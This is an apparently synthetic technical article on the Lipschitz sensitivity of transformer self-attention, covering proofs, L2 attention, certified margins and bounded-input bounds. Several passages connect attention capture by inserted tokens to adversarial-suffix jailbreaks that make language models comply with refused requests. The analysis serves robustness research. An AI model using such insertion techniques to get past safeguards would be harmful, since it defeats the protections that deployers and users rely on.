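# Lipschitz Properties of Self-Attention and Transformer Sensitivity to Inserted Tokens

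## Attention, Lipschitz constants and inserted tokens

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are small units such as words, parts of words or patches of an image. Nearly all large language models and many image classifiers are transformers. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and self-attention makes the vector at one position depend on the vectors at the others.

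The output of self-attention can change very quickly when its input changes slightly. A Lipschitz constant measures how quickly a function's output can change. It matters for security because small alterations rarely fool a network whose output changes slowly. Self-attention also divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens present, so a few added tokens can end up with most of it. Some attacks on language models add tokens to the prompt. For example, an attacker can append an adversarial suffix, a short string found by automated search, to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. These facts may be connected, but testing that requires some definitions.

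### How an attention head works

A language model first replaces each token with a learned vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network that acts on every position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top guess for the next token.

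Only the attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives that position a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is the attention score of that pair, and it determines how much of the other token's value enters the output. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper in which Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, gives the formula for one head as

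$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax works on each row of scores. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which leaves positive numbers that sum to 1. These are the attention weights.

In a small example with invented numbers, an attention head processes the four tokens "the red car stopped". To compute its output at "stopped", the head uses the query (2, 0, 1, 0) and divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}=2$, since $d_k=4$.

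| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | (1, 0) |
| red | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (1, 1) |
| car | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | (0, 2) |
| stopped | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (2, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.66, 1.27). The head multiplies this by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "stopped". Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, "car" would have received 0.78 of the weight instead of 0.53. The division is there because keys with many components tend to produce large dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these push the softmax into regions where its gradients nearly vanish and training stalls.

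Language models add a causal mask because, during training, they predict every next token of a text at once and must do so without using later tokens. The head discards every score between a query and a key that comes after it, usually by setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax. In the example, the mask changes nothing for "stopped", which comes last, but "red" can attend only to "the" and itself. The mask also limits an attacker, because an inserted token can influence only its own position and later ones. Image transformers usually have no mask, so an extra patch can affect every position.

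Most transformers also normalize each vector before it enters an attention layer. Layer normalization, as defined in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Before that scale and shift, a vector with $d$ entries always comes out with length $\sqrt d$, whatever its original length. So in practice, the token vectors that attention receives have length at most some fixed radius $R$. However, normalization is itself very sensitive to small changes when a vector's entries are almost equal, because it divides by their standard deviation, and this sensitivity grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

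### Lipschitz constants and the Jacobian

A function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The smallest $K$ that works for all pairs is the global Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives simple examples on the number line. The function $\tanh(x)$ has a finite constant because its slope never exceeds 1. The exponential $e^x$ has none because its slope, also $e^x$, grows without bound, from 1 at zero to about 22,000 at $x=10$. If $x$ is guaranteed to stay below $R$, then $K=e^R$ works, but this constant depends on the range and may be too large to be useful when $R$ is large.

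The local Lipschitz constant describes how a function behaves near one input. For functions with many inputs and outputs, it is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. This norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Kim and colleagues recall from older work that if a differentiable function has a finite global constant, that constant is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of the Jacobian's norm over all inputs.

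If the softmax gives weights $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the weight $p_i$ changes with its own score at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and with another token's score at the rate $-p_ip_j$. For "car" the first rate is about 0.25. The matrix of these rates stretches a change in the scores most when two tokens hold half the weight each, and the factor is then exactly ½. Luo and colleagues prove that ½ is the softmax's global Lipschitz constant, correcting a value of 1 in earlier literature. When one token holds nearly all the weight, every rate is close to zero.

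The softmax by itself is fairly insensitive to small changes in its input, as the example shows. Raising the first entry of the key for "car" from 1 to 1.1, with everything else fixed, moves the output from (0.66, 1.27) to about (0.63, 1.30), a change of roughly 0.05. The complete head behaves differently because the token vectors enter it as queries, keys and values, which multiply one another. Kim and colleagues prove that it has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

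If every layer of a network has a finite Lipschitz constant, the network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and most common activation functions have constant 1. The product is easy to compute but can be far larger than the network's true constant, because the worst direction of each layer need not line up with the worst direction of the next.

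### The margin certificate

Lipschitz constants entered the study of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model errs, because they yield a proof that no such alteration exists below a certain size. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the standard version. Let a classifier's logits be $L$-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, and let the margin $m$ be the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. Then no change to the input of length less than

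$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the prediction.

To flip the prediction, some rival logit has to overtake the winner, so the difference between the two has to fall from at least $m$ to zero. That difference is the dot product of the logit vector with a vector of length $\sqrt2$ that has a 1 in the winner's place, a −1 in the rival's, and zeros elsewhere. When the input moves by a distance $\varepsilon$, the logits move by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the difference changes by at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, and the winner stays ahead as long as this is smaller than $m$. The Lipschitz bound applies only to the logits, because the predicted label jumps from one class to another at a boundary and so cannot be a Lipschitz function of the input.

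A large margin does not by itself guarantee stability. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, compares two classifiers around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. By the certificate's formula, its logits must therefore have a constant of at least about 100. The other network has a constant of 1 by construction. Its certified radius is about 0.24, more than three times that distance, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

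A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same throughout the certified region, even if that answer is wrong. The bound on $L$ also has to be tight enough to give a useful radius. For a small image network trained without any control on its constant, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. They based the estimate on the steepest gradients they could find, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller. For transformers, the layer-by-layer product gives no finite bound, because one of its factors is infinite. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older image architecture.

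### Perturbing a vector and inserting a token

These certificates assume an attacker who shifts an existing input by a short distance. The assumption is natural for images, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter. Text cannot be changed so slightly, because a vocabulary is a finite list with one embedding for each entry. An attacker who replaces "car" with "truck" moves that token's vector the full distance between the two embeddings. If that distance exceeds the certified radius, the certificate does not cover the change.

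Insertion fits the Lipschitz framework even less well. The attention formula acts on a matrix with one row per token, and a Lipschitz constant compares two matrices of the same shape. Adding a token to a four-token sentence gives a matrix with five rows, so the distance between the old and new inputs is undefined. Padding the shorter text with blank rows makes the shapes match, but a token inserted at the front still pushes every later token down a row, so the matrices differ in almost every row although the texts differ by one token. A suffix avoids this shift, but its rows still change from blank to full-length vectors.

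In the four-token example, suppose we insert a meaningless token "zx" between "car" and "stopped", with key (4, 0, 0, 0) and value (3, −1), and leave the existing keys, queries and values unchanged. The new token's score is 8, or 4 after the division, and it receives 0.80 of the weight. The share of "car" drops from 0.53 to 0.11. The output at "stopped" goes from (0.66, 1.27) to (2.53, −0.54), a move of about 2.6, compared with 0.05 for the small change to the key for "car".

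A small Jacobian does not prevent this. If "car" held 0.999 of the weight, the softmax would be almost flat, and small changes to the existing scores would hardly move the weights. Yet an inserted token whose scaled score was 7 higher than that of "car" would take 0.999 of the weight. A real vocabulary may not contain a token that can reach such a score, and bounded inputs limit how high the score can be.

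Counting edits gives a usable distance for text. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one into the other, and it satisfies the usual axioms of a distance. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) that trains text classifiers to be 1-Lipschitz in this distance, so that the margin certifies a number of edits instead of a Euclidean radius. The classifiers are convolutional and have no attention. Adding a suffix of twenty tokens already takes at least twenty edits.

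Euclidean constants still matter for insertion. After the first attention layer, the inserted token has changed the vectors at the positions that attend to it. For the later layers, this is an ordinary perturbation of existing vectors, though perhaps a large one, and their Lipschitz constants limit how much it can grow. The effect of an insertion attack therefore depends first on how attention distributes weight and then on how strongly the remaining layers amplify the change, and these two stages require different mathematics.

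Attacks on language models can be explained by smoothness in general or by the structure of attention. The generic smoothness argument relies on amplification. It holds that networks have large Lipschitz constants and many input dimensions, so some harmful change is always within reach, with or without attention. Convolutional image classifiers, which have no attention, are indeed easy to fool. The attention-specific account relies on tokens sharing a fixed amount of attention weight. Unlike the generic argument, it implies, for example, that successful suffixes should draw unusual amounts of attention and that limiting how much a token can draw should make attacks harder. The question is whether this account explains the attacks better than the generic one.

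## Why dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Kim and colleagues prove that attention has no finite global constant by first treating the simplest case, in which every token is a single number instead of a vector. They leave out the value matrix, because it is a fixed linear map and cannot cancel the effect unless it is zero. What remains of the head is

$$f(X)=\mathrm{softmax}(a\,XX^\top)\,X,$$

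where $X$ is the column of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and $a$ is the query weight times the key weight, which must not be zero. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $a\,x_ix_j$. If $P_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ places on token $j$, then the output at position $i$ is $f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$, a weighted average of the tokens.

To show that the global constant is infinite, it is enough to find one entry of the Jacobian that grows without limit.

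### The variance term

The entry that Kim and colleagues use is the rate at which the output at position $i$ changes with the token at the same position. That token enters the formula three times, as a query, as a key and as a value, and each role contributes one term:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}_i+a\,x_iP_{ii}(x_i-f_i)+P_{ii}.$$

The last term comes from the value and always lies between 0 and 1. The middle term comes from the key. Moving $x_i$ changes the token's score with itself, which changes the output by an amount that depends on how far $x_i$ is from the current average.

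The first term comes from the query. Since $x_i$ multiplies every token in its row of scores, moving it changes the score of token $j$ at the rate $a\,x_j$. Tokens far from zero therefore gain or lose score fastest, and they also pull the average hardest when their weight changes. Summed over all tokens, the effect is $a$ times

$$\mathrm{Var}_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j^2-\Big(\sum_j P_{ij}x_j\Big)^2,$$

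which is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, or in other words their average squared distance from $f_i$.

Spreading the tokens out does not always make this variance large. As the scores move apart, the softmax usually puts nearly all the weight on one token, and the variance under such lopsided weights is tiny. The proof gets around this by setting $x_i=0$. Every score in row $i$ is then zero, so each token receives a weight of exactly $1/N$, however far away it lies. The key term vanishes, and the derivative becomes $1/N$ plus $a$ times the ordinary variance of the tokens. Nothing limits how far apart the other tokens can be, so nothing limits the derivative. (If $a$ is negative, the derivative heads towards minus infinity, which is just as bad.)

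### A worked example

For three tokens $x=(0,t,-t)$ with $a=1$, the average is 0 and the variance is $2t^2/3$, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is $(1+2t^2)/3$. The table also gives the first output, computed from the formula for $f$, after the first token moves from 0 to 0.1. Before the move, that output is 0 for every $t$.

| $t$ | Derivative at 0 | Weight on $t$ after the move | First output after the move |
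|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.66 | 5.76 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 0.99995 | 99.995 |

The output moves about as far as the input when $t=1$ and a thousand times as far when $t=100$. For any constant $K$, a large enough $t$ makes the output move more than $K$ times as far as the input, so $K$ cannot be a Lipschitz constant.

With the first token at 0, the three tokens share the weight equally. Moving it to 0.1 gives the other two tokens scores of $0.1t$ and $-0.1t$. When $t$ is 1, these scores differ by only 0.2 and the weights barely change. When $t$ is 100, the scores differ by 20, and since the softmax exponentiates them, one token gets about 500 million times the weight of the other. The output moves from the average of all three tokens to almost exactly the value of one of them, which is 100 away. The derivative grows with the square of $t$ because $t$ determines both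 how fast the weight shifts and how far the output moves.

The products around the softmax, rather than the softmax itself, leave attention with no finite Lipschitz constant. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, extends the softmax's constant of ½ to every $p$-norm, a family of ways to measure length that includes the Euclidean norm ($p=2$) and the ∞-norm, the largest absolute entry of a vector. By Kim and colleagues' theorem, attention has no finite constant in any of these norms.

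The sensitivity nearly disappears once one token holds almost all the attention weight. With $t=10$, the derivative is 67 when the first token is at 0 but only about 0.009 when it is at 1, because the token at 10 then holds more than 0.999 of the weight.

### From numbers to vectors

When tokens are vectors, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, whose diagonal entries are the variances of the tokens' coordinates. The same choice of a zero token lets these entries grow without limit. A layer with several heads also has no global Lipschitz constant, since it only combines the heads' outputs linearly.

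Kim and colleagues show that the zero-token argument still works in general when an attention layer adds a constant bias vector to each query and key, because one can instead choose a token whose query exactly cancels the bias. The argument also works with a causal mask if the zero token comes last, because it still attends to all the others.

As a check, gradient ascent was used to search for inputs that increase the Jacobian norm of a trained dot-product layer. The norm kept rising, as the theorem predicts.

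This does not depend on sequence length. Luo and colleagues explain the theorem by noting that the known bounds grow with both sequence length and input size, but unbounded input size is enough. The example above uses at most three tokens, and two would suffice, since the derivative at $(0,t)$ is $\tfrac12+t^2/4$, which grows without bound as $t$ increases.

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues trace the failure to the fact that a zero token weights all the others equally, wherever they are. Their alternative replaces the dot product with a squared distance, so that a token's weight falls as it moves away:

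$$P_{ij}\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i^\top W^Q-x_j^\top W^K\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are the query and key matrices, and each row of weights still sums to 1. This is called L2 self-attention, after the Euclidean norm.

In the three-token example, with query and key weights of 1, a token at distance $t$ now has a weight proportional to $e^{-t^2}$. Its contribution to the variance is proportional to $t^2e^{-t^2}$, which tends to zero as $t$ grows. At $t = 1$, 10 and 100, the derivative is now 1.42, 1.00 and 1.00, compared with 1, 67 and 6,667 under dot-product attention.

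For $N$ tokens, the variance is at most $c$, where $c\,e^{c+1}=N-1$. Distances here are the ones the softmax uses, after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The variance is largest when all the other tokens are at distance $\sqrt{1+c}$ from the query. Closer tokens would be less spread out, and more distant ones would lose too much weight. The bound is 0.46 for 3 tokens, 4.4 for 1,000 and about 10.5 for a million, so it grows a little more slowly than $\log N$. It grows because many distant tokens can together hold a substantial share of the weight even though each one has very little.

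This only works if queries and keys share a matrix, $W^Q=W^K$. Suppose the query weight is 2, the key weight is 1, and the two tokens are $t$ and $3t$. The first token's query is $2t$, which is at distance $t$ from both keys, so the two tokens split the weight evenly for every $t$, as they did with the zero token. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is then $\tfrac12-t^2$, which is −99.5 at $t=10$. When the matrices are the same, a token's query equals its own key, so its distance to itself is always zero and a token with a distant key always gets less weight.

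The theorem also requires multiplying each head's output by $A=W^QW^{Q\top}/\sqrt{d_k}$. A head's query matrix usually maps tokens to a lower-dimensional space, so tokens can move in some directions without changing the distances the head computes. Two tokens could therefore be very far apart even when the computed distance between them is small. Multiplying by $A$ removes those directions from the output. Kim and colleagues expect this to do little harm because a freely learned value matrix follows.

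With both changes, a single head, before its value and output matrices, satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}_\infty\le\|W^Q\|_\infty\|W^{Q\top}\|_\infty\Big(4c+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Lip}_2\le\frac{\sqrt N\,\|W^Q\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(4c+1).$$

The first bound is $O(\log N)$ and the second is $O(\sqrt N\log N)$. In the one-dimensional case with a query weight of 1 and 1,000 tokens, they are about 19 and 590. The extra $\sqrt N$ arises because Kim and colleagues bound each token's output separately, then combine the $N$ bounds as if one perturbation were the worst for every token. The second bound may therefore be looser than necessary.

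They tested both bounds by searching for inputs with the largest Jacobian norm, using one-dimensional tokens. In the ∞-norm, for sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens, the largest norms they found stayed below the bound but grew at about the same rate. In the 2-norm, the results were noisier and the growth seemed closer to $\log N$, so either the bound is loose or the search failed to find the worst inputs. The guarantee weakens as the text gets longer, which Brau and colleagues give as the drawback of this approach.

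### Invertible networks and the cost in quality

Kim and colleagues used L2 attention to build invertible networks, not to defend against attacks. One can recover the input of an invertible network exactly from its output, and some generative models need this property to compute the probability of a piece of data.

A transformer layer adds its result to its input, computing $y=x+f(x)$. If $f$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the layer is invertible, and $x$ can be recovered by starting with any guess and repeatedly replacing it with $y-f(x)$, where $x$ is the current guess. Each step multiplies the error by at most the Lipschitz constant, so the guesses converge to the one correct answer. One can guarantee a constant below 1 by dividing the attention layer's output by an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant, then multiplying by a number slightly below 1. This method does not work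 for dot-product attention because no finite bound exists.

The recipe's failure does not prove that a dot-product layer cannot be inverted, so "The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention" tested whether one can be. The experiment used randomly initialized layers with 8 heads and 64 tokens, with one token set to zero, the others drawn at random, and the layer scaled by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Fixed-point iteration recovered the inputs of L2 attention when the scaling was small enough, but it did not recover those of dot-product attention, even with trained weights.

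To measure how much these changes reduced quality, they trained small language models to predict the next character on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With a tuned learning-rate schedule, replacing the dot product with distance made almost no difference. Sharing the query and key matrix made the predictions slightly worse, and restoring the lost parameters did not help. Dividing by the Lipschitz bound hurt the predictions noticeably more for the same number of layers.

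They also trained the models with a fixed learning rate. The table gives the best test loss for each depth (negative log-likelihood, lower is better).

| Layers | Dot product | L2, shared matrix | L2, divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

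The invertible model needed about twice as many layers to come close to the others. Both L2 models trained stably up to 18 layers, the most that would fit on one GPU, whereas the dot-product model did not train beyond 10. With five layers, one pass through the training data took 110 seconds for the dot product, 108 for L2 attention with a shared matrix and 127 for the invertible version. These were small models on a small dataset, so the results are weak evidence about how these changes would affect a large language model.

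Researchers have used L2 attention more for its stability than for its invertibility, mainly in training generative adversarial networks. In these, one network generates images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training tends to go better when the discriminator is Lipschitz. *ViTGAN* (2021) uses L2 attention with a shared matrix in a transformer discriminator. On bedroom photographs, it scored 2.65 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 218.1 for a plain transformer version. The two versions differ in several other ways, so the improvement cannot be attributed to L2 attention alone. ViTGAN's formula also leaves out the matrix $A$, so Kim and colleagues' bound does not apply to it as written.

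Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, made the same substitution in a model with a billion parameters. The paper reports that adding ordinary attention layers to the model's convolutional predecessor often made training collapse, "possibly because" dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. This guess is reasonable, but the successful replacement does not confirm it.

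### Bounded inputs and text attacks

The theorem assumes that tokens can be arbitrarily large. If their entries stay within a fixed range, dot-product attention on sequences of a fixed length does have a finite Lipschitz constant, because its derivatives are continuous and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a maximum. In the example, if $t$ cannot exceed 10, the derivative at 0 cannot exceed 67.

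Kim and colleagues note that attention is Lipschitz on bounded domains, and Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) independently proved it in *On the Regularity of Attention*. Real models meet this condition in several ways. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem* (2022) relies on pixel values lying between 0 and 1. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that transformers in general have a finite number of possible inputs, which are therefore bounded.

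Normalization layers have the same effect inside the network. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) observe in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the resulting radius depends only on the normalization's parameters. Implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to limit layer normalization's own sensitivity, and Kim and colleagues prove that layer normalization with this constant is Lipschitz. Their bound, which they describe as loose, grows like $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. For the common choice of $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ is about 316.

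The mechanism behind the proof remains after normalization. Normalization may rule out a token at exactly zero, but a token whose query gives every key the same score would spread its weight just as evenly. Normalization does limit the variance, which cannot exceed $R^2$ if every token has norm at most $R$. Finding the size of the constant on bounded inputs requires a separate analysis.

The theorem is also not evidence that attention makes language models easy to attack. Luo and colleagues write that the Lipschitz continuity of attention governs sensitivity to perturbations "such as token-level adversarial attacks", but an attacker who types text cannot use the construction in the proof, because it needs token vectors of unlimited length and no vocabulary contains them. An infinite constant rules out one kind of guarantee over the whole space of vectors, but it does not mean that any of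 the texts a person could enter is harmful.

The proof relies on tokens with very different values sharing the attention weight. Once an inserted token captures a head, that token holds nearly all the weight and the variance term is close to zero, so the head is not in the state the proof uses.

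## How sensitive attention is when its inputs are bounded

If token vectors have a maximum length $R$, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. The constant depends on $R$, the number of tokens $n$, and how the attention weights are distributed across the tokens.

### Where the radius comes from

The radius comes from the normalization layers. Most current transformers place them just before attention, whereas the original transformer normalized the residual stream after each layer had added its output. Castin and colleagues note that in both designs the vectors that reach attention lie on an ellipsoid, which the learned scale and shift determine. RMSNorm, a simpler variant common in recent language models, skips the subtraction of the mean and computes

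$$\mathrm{norm}(x)=s\odot\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

where $s$ is a learned scale that multiplies the vector entry by entry.

The resulting vector lengths are moderate. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose vectors have 768 entries, the average length before training was 27.7, which is $\sqrt{768}$. In BERT, a text model from 2018, the average was about 15.5 in one attention layer and 21.5 in another.

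A bound on attention alone does not cover the normalization step. Without the learned scale, RMSNorm multiplies a small change perpendicular to $x$ by $\sqrt d/\|x\|$ and removes a change along $x$. With 768 entries, this factor is 0.1 for a vector of length 277 and 100 for a vector of length 0.277, and it grows without bound as $x$ shrinks to zero. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding RMSNorm and attention together by moving the learned scale into the weight matrices and using their theorem with $R=1$. That bounds attention on the unit sphere, but the sensitivity of the combined map still includes the factor $1/\|x\|$. The combined map therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant only if $x$ is kept away from zero or, as in layer normalization, a small $\epsilon$ in the denominator caps the factor.

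The same $\epsilon$ matters when normalization takes place inside attention. Scaled cosine similarity attention divides queries and keys by their lengths, which keeps the scores in a fixed range. Every term of Nair's bound for this design contains $\epsilon^{-1/2}$, and the largest also grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, that term is about $3\times10^8$ times the norm of the key matrix, before the design's own scaling factors. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note that the official code of LipsFormer, an image transformer that uses such attention, sets $\epsilon$ to zero. LipsFormer may therefore have no bound.

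### A bound that grows with the square root of the length

For one attention head and $n$ tokens of length at most $R$, Castin and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\sqrt3\,\|V\|\Big(\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $V$ is the value matrix. $A$ combines the query and key matrices and includes the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so that the scaled score between the query of $x_i$ and the key of $x_j$ is $x_i^\top A^\top x_j$. (L2 attention has a different matrix of the same name.)

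The proof considers a token's roles as query, key and value. The table shows how much each role can change the output, before multiplication by $V$, when the tokens move slightly and the combined length of their movements is 1.

| Role of the moved token | Largest change at one position | Sum of squares over all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | $n$ |
| Key | $\|A\|R^2$ | $n\,\|A\|^2R^4$ |
| Query | $\|A\|R^2$ times that position's own movement | $\|A\|^2R^4$ |

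The factor $R^2$ is the largest possible variance of the tokens under the attention weights. Two opposite tokens of length $R$, each with half the weight, reach this maximum. The factor $\sqrt3$ appears because the square of a sum of three numbers is at most three times the sum of their squares.

The last column sums to $\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n$, with $n+1$ where the theorem has $4n+1$. Castin and colleagues' proof also gives $n+1$, as does their theorem for masked attention. The published bound for unmasked attention is therefore correct but up to twice as large as necessary.

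The table also shows where the dependence on sequence length comes from. A token's query affects only the output at its own position, but its key and value affect every position that attends to it, so changing one token can change all $n$ outputs. If each output changes by the same amount, the Euclidean norm of the total change is $\sqrt n$ times that amount. The sensitivity in Kim and colleagues' zero-token example comes from the query, so it grows with $R^2$ and not with $n$.

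Castin and colleagues call the bound tight, but only in its growth with $n$. With $V$ and $A$ as identity matrices, $R=10$ and $n=1000$, the upper bound is about 5,500 if its formula uses $n+1$ and 11,000 if it uses $4n+1$. Their lower bound is about 32, and the zero-token construction gives about 100, so the true constant is between about 100 and 5,500.

### When one token draws most of the attention

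The simplest way to reach $\sqrt n$ is attention capture, in which one or a few tokens receive most of the weight of many queries. If all 100 positions in a text give all their weight to the same token and $V$ is the identity, every output is a copy of that token. Moving the token by 0.1 then moves each of the 100 outputs by 0.1, so the whole output changes by $\sqrt{100\times0.1^2}=1$, ten times as much as the input. If only a quarter of the positions attend to the token, the factor is $\sqrt{25}=5$.

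Castin and colleagues arrive at this case by multiplying a fixed set of tokens by a growing $R$. The gaps between the scores grow with $R^2$, so each position puts almost all its weight on the token with its highest score. The key and query terms vanish because the variance falls faster than $R^2$ grows. Only the value term remains, and it is at most $\|V\|\sqrt n$. If $V$ is the identity and one token has the highest score for a fixed fraction of all positions, the Lipschitz constant is within a fixed factor of $\sqrt n$.

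The result excludes ties, in which two tokens share the highest score for some position. Exact ties almost never occur in randomly chosen tokens, but near ties can matter. One example is the three tokens $(0.001R,\,R,\,-R)$, a slight change to the example $(0,t,-t)$ from the proof that attention has no global constant. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is about 67 at $R=10$ and 413 at $R=30$, and it falls below 1 by $R=100$. Attention can therefore be very sensitive for token vectors of realistic length when a token's query gives nearly equal scores to two distant keys.

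Castin and colleagues' lower bound also relies on capture. An eigenvector of $A$ is a direction that $A$ only stretches or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If $A$ reverses some direction, the construction places one token at distance $R$ along it and the other $n-1$ tokens at the opposite point. Each of the others then scores the lone token higher than its own group. If $A$ has a positive eigenvalue instead, the lone token lies twice as far out as the rest in the same direction, which also gives it a higher score. With $V$ equal to the identity, the result in both cases is

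$$\mathrm{Lip}\ge\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the larger of two numbers: the size of the most negative eigenvalue and one eighth of the largest positive one. The fraction $1/(1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma})$ is the weight that the lone token receives from each of the others. For 101 tokens, the bound is 10 when $R^2\gamma=10$ but only 0.7 when $R^2\gamma=1$, because the lone token then has too small an advantage over 100 competitors.

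The bound stays above $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ as long as $n\le1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$. Castin and colleagues found $R^2\gamma$ between about 100 and 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. Even at 100, the limit is about $10^{87}$ tokens, far longer than any real text. These matrices can therefore support capture at any practical length, but only if the tokens are in the right positions. A sequence of identical tokens has a local Lipschitz constant of 1 at any length (again with $V$ the identity).

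Masked attention has the same bounds with $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$, but the mask restricts which tokens can reach the worst case. The 20th token from the end can capture at most 20 positions, so its value can change the output by a factor of at most $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ (times $\|V\|$), while a token at the start can capture all $n$ positions. A suffix at the end of a prompt can capture few positions at first, but more as the model generates its answer.

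### A bound that does not depend on length

Since $\sqrt n$ grows without limit, a bound that holds for every length needs a different approach. Castin and colleagues, building on earlier work by Geshkovski and colleagues, treat a text as a distribution that records what share of the tokens lies at each point. Repeating every token ten times leaves the distribution unchanged. The distance between two distributions is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square movement that turns one into the other. In this distance, attention has a constant of at most

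$$\|V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

This also bounds the ordinary Lipschitz constant for a text of any length. With $\|V\|=1$ and $\|A\|R^2=100$, however, it is about $2\times10^{89}$, and the length-dependent bound is smaller for texts of up to about $10^{174}$ tokens.

An exponential factor in the bound is unavoidable. In the construction with one lone token, let the other group grow to about $e^{2R^2\gamma}$ tokens. Their number then offsets their lower scores, so the lone token receives half the weight, where the softmax is most sensitive. Castin and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant in this case is about $\tfrac12\gamma R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$. Dividing an attention layer by the length-independent bound would make it 1-Lipschitz but would nearly erase its output on ordinary texts. Castin and colleagues consider dividing by the length-dependent bound more promising for image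 transformers, which always process the same number of patches.

### What BERT and GPT-2 showed

To see how close ordinary text comes to the worst case, Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant in BERT and GPT-2, which each have 12 attention layers with 12 heads per layer. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles into passages of 2 to 100 tokens, ten for each even length, and recorded the vectors entering an attention layer. For 100 tokens, the Jacobian of one layer has almost six billion entries, so they computed its norm without writing it out. They used power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector until the vector converges to the direction the Jacobian stretches most.

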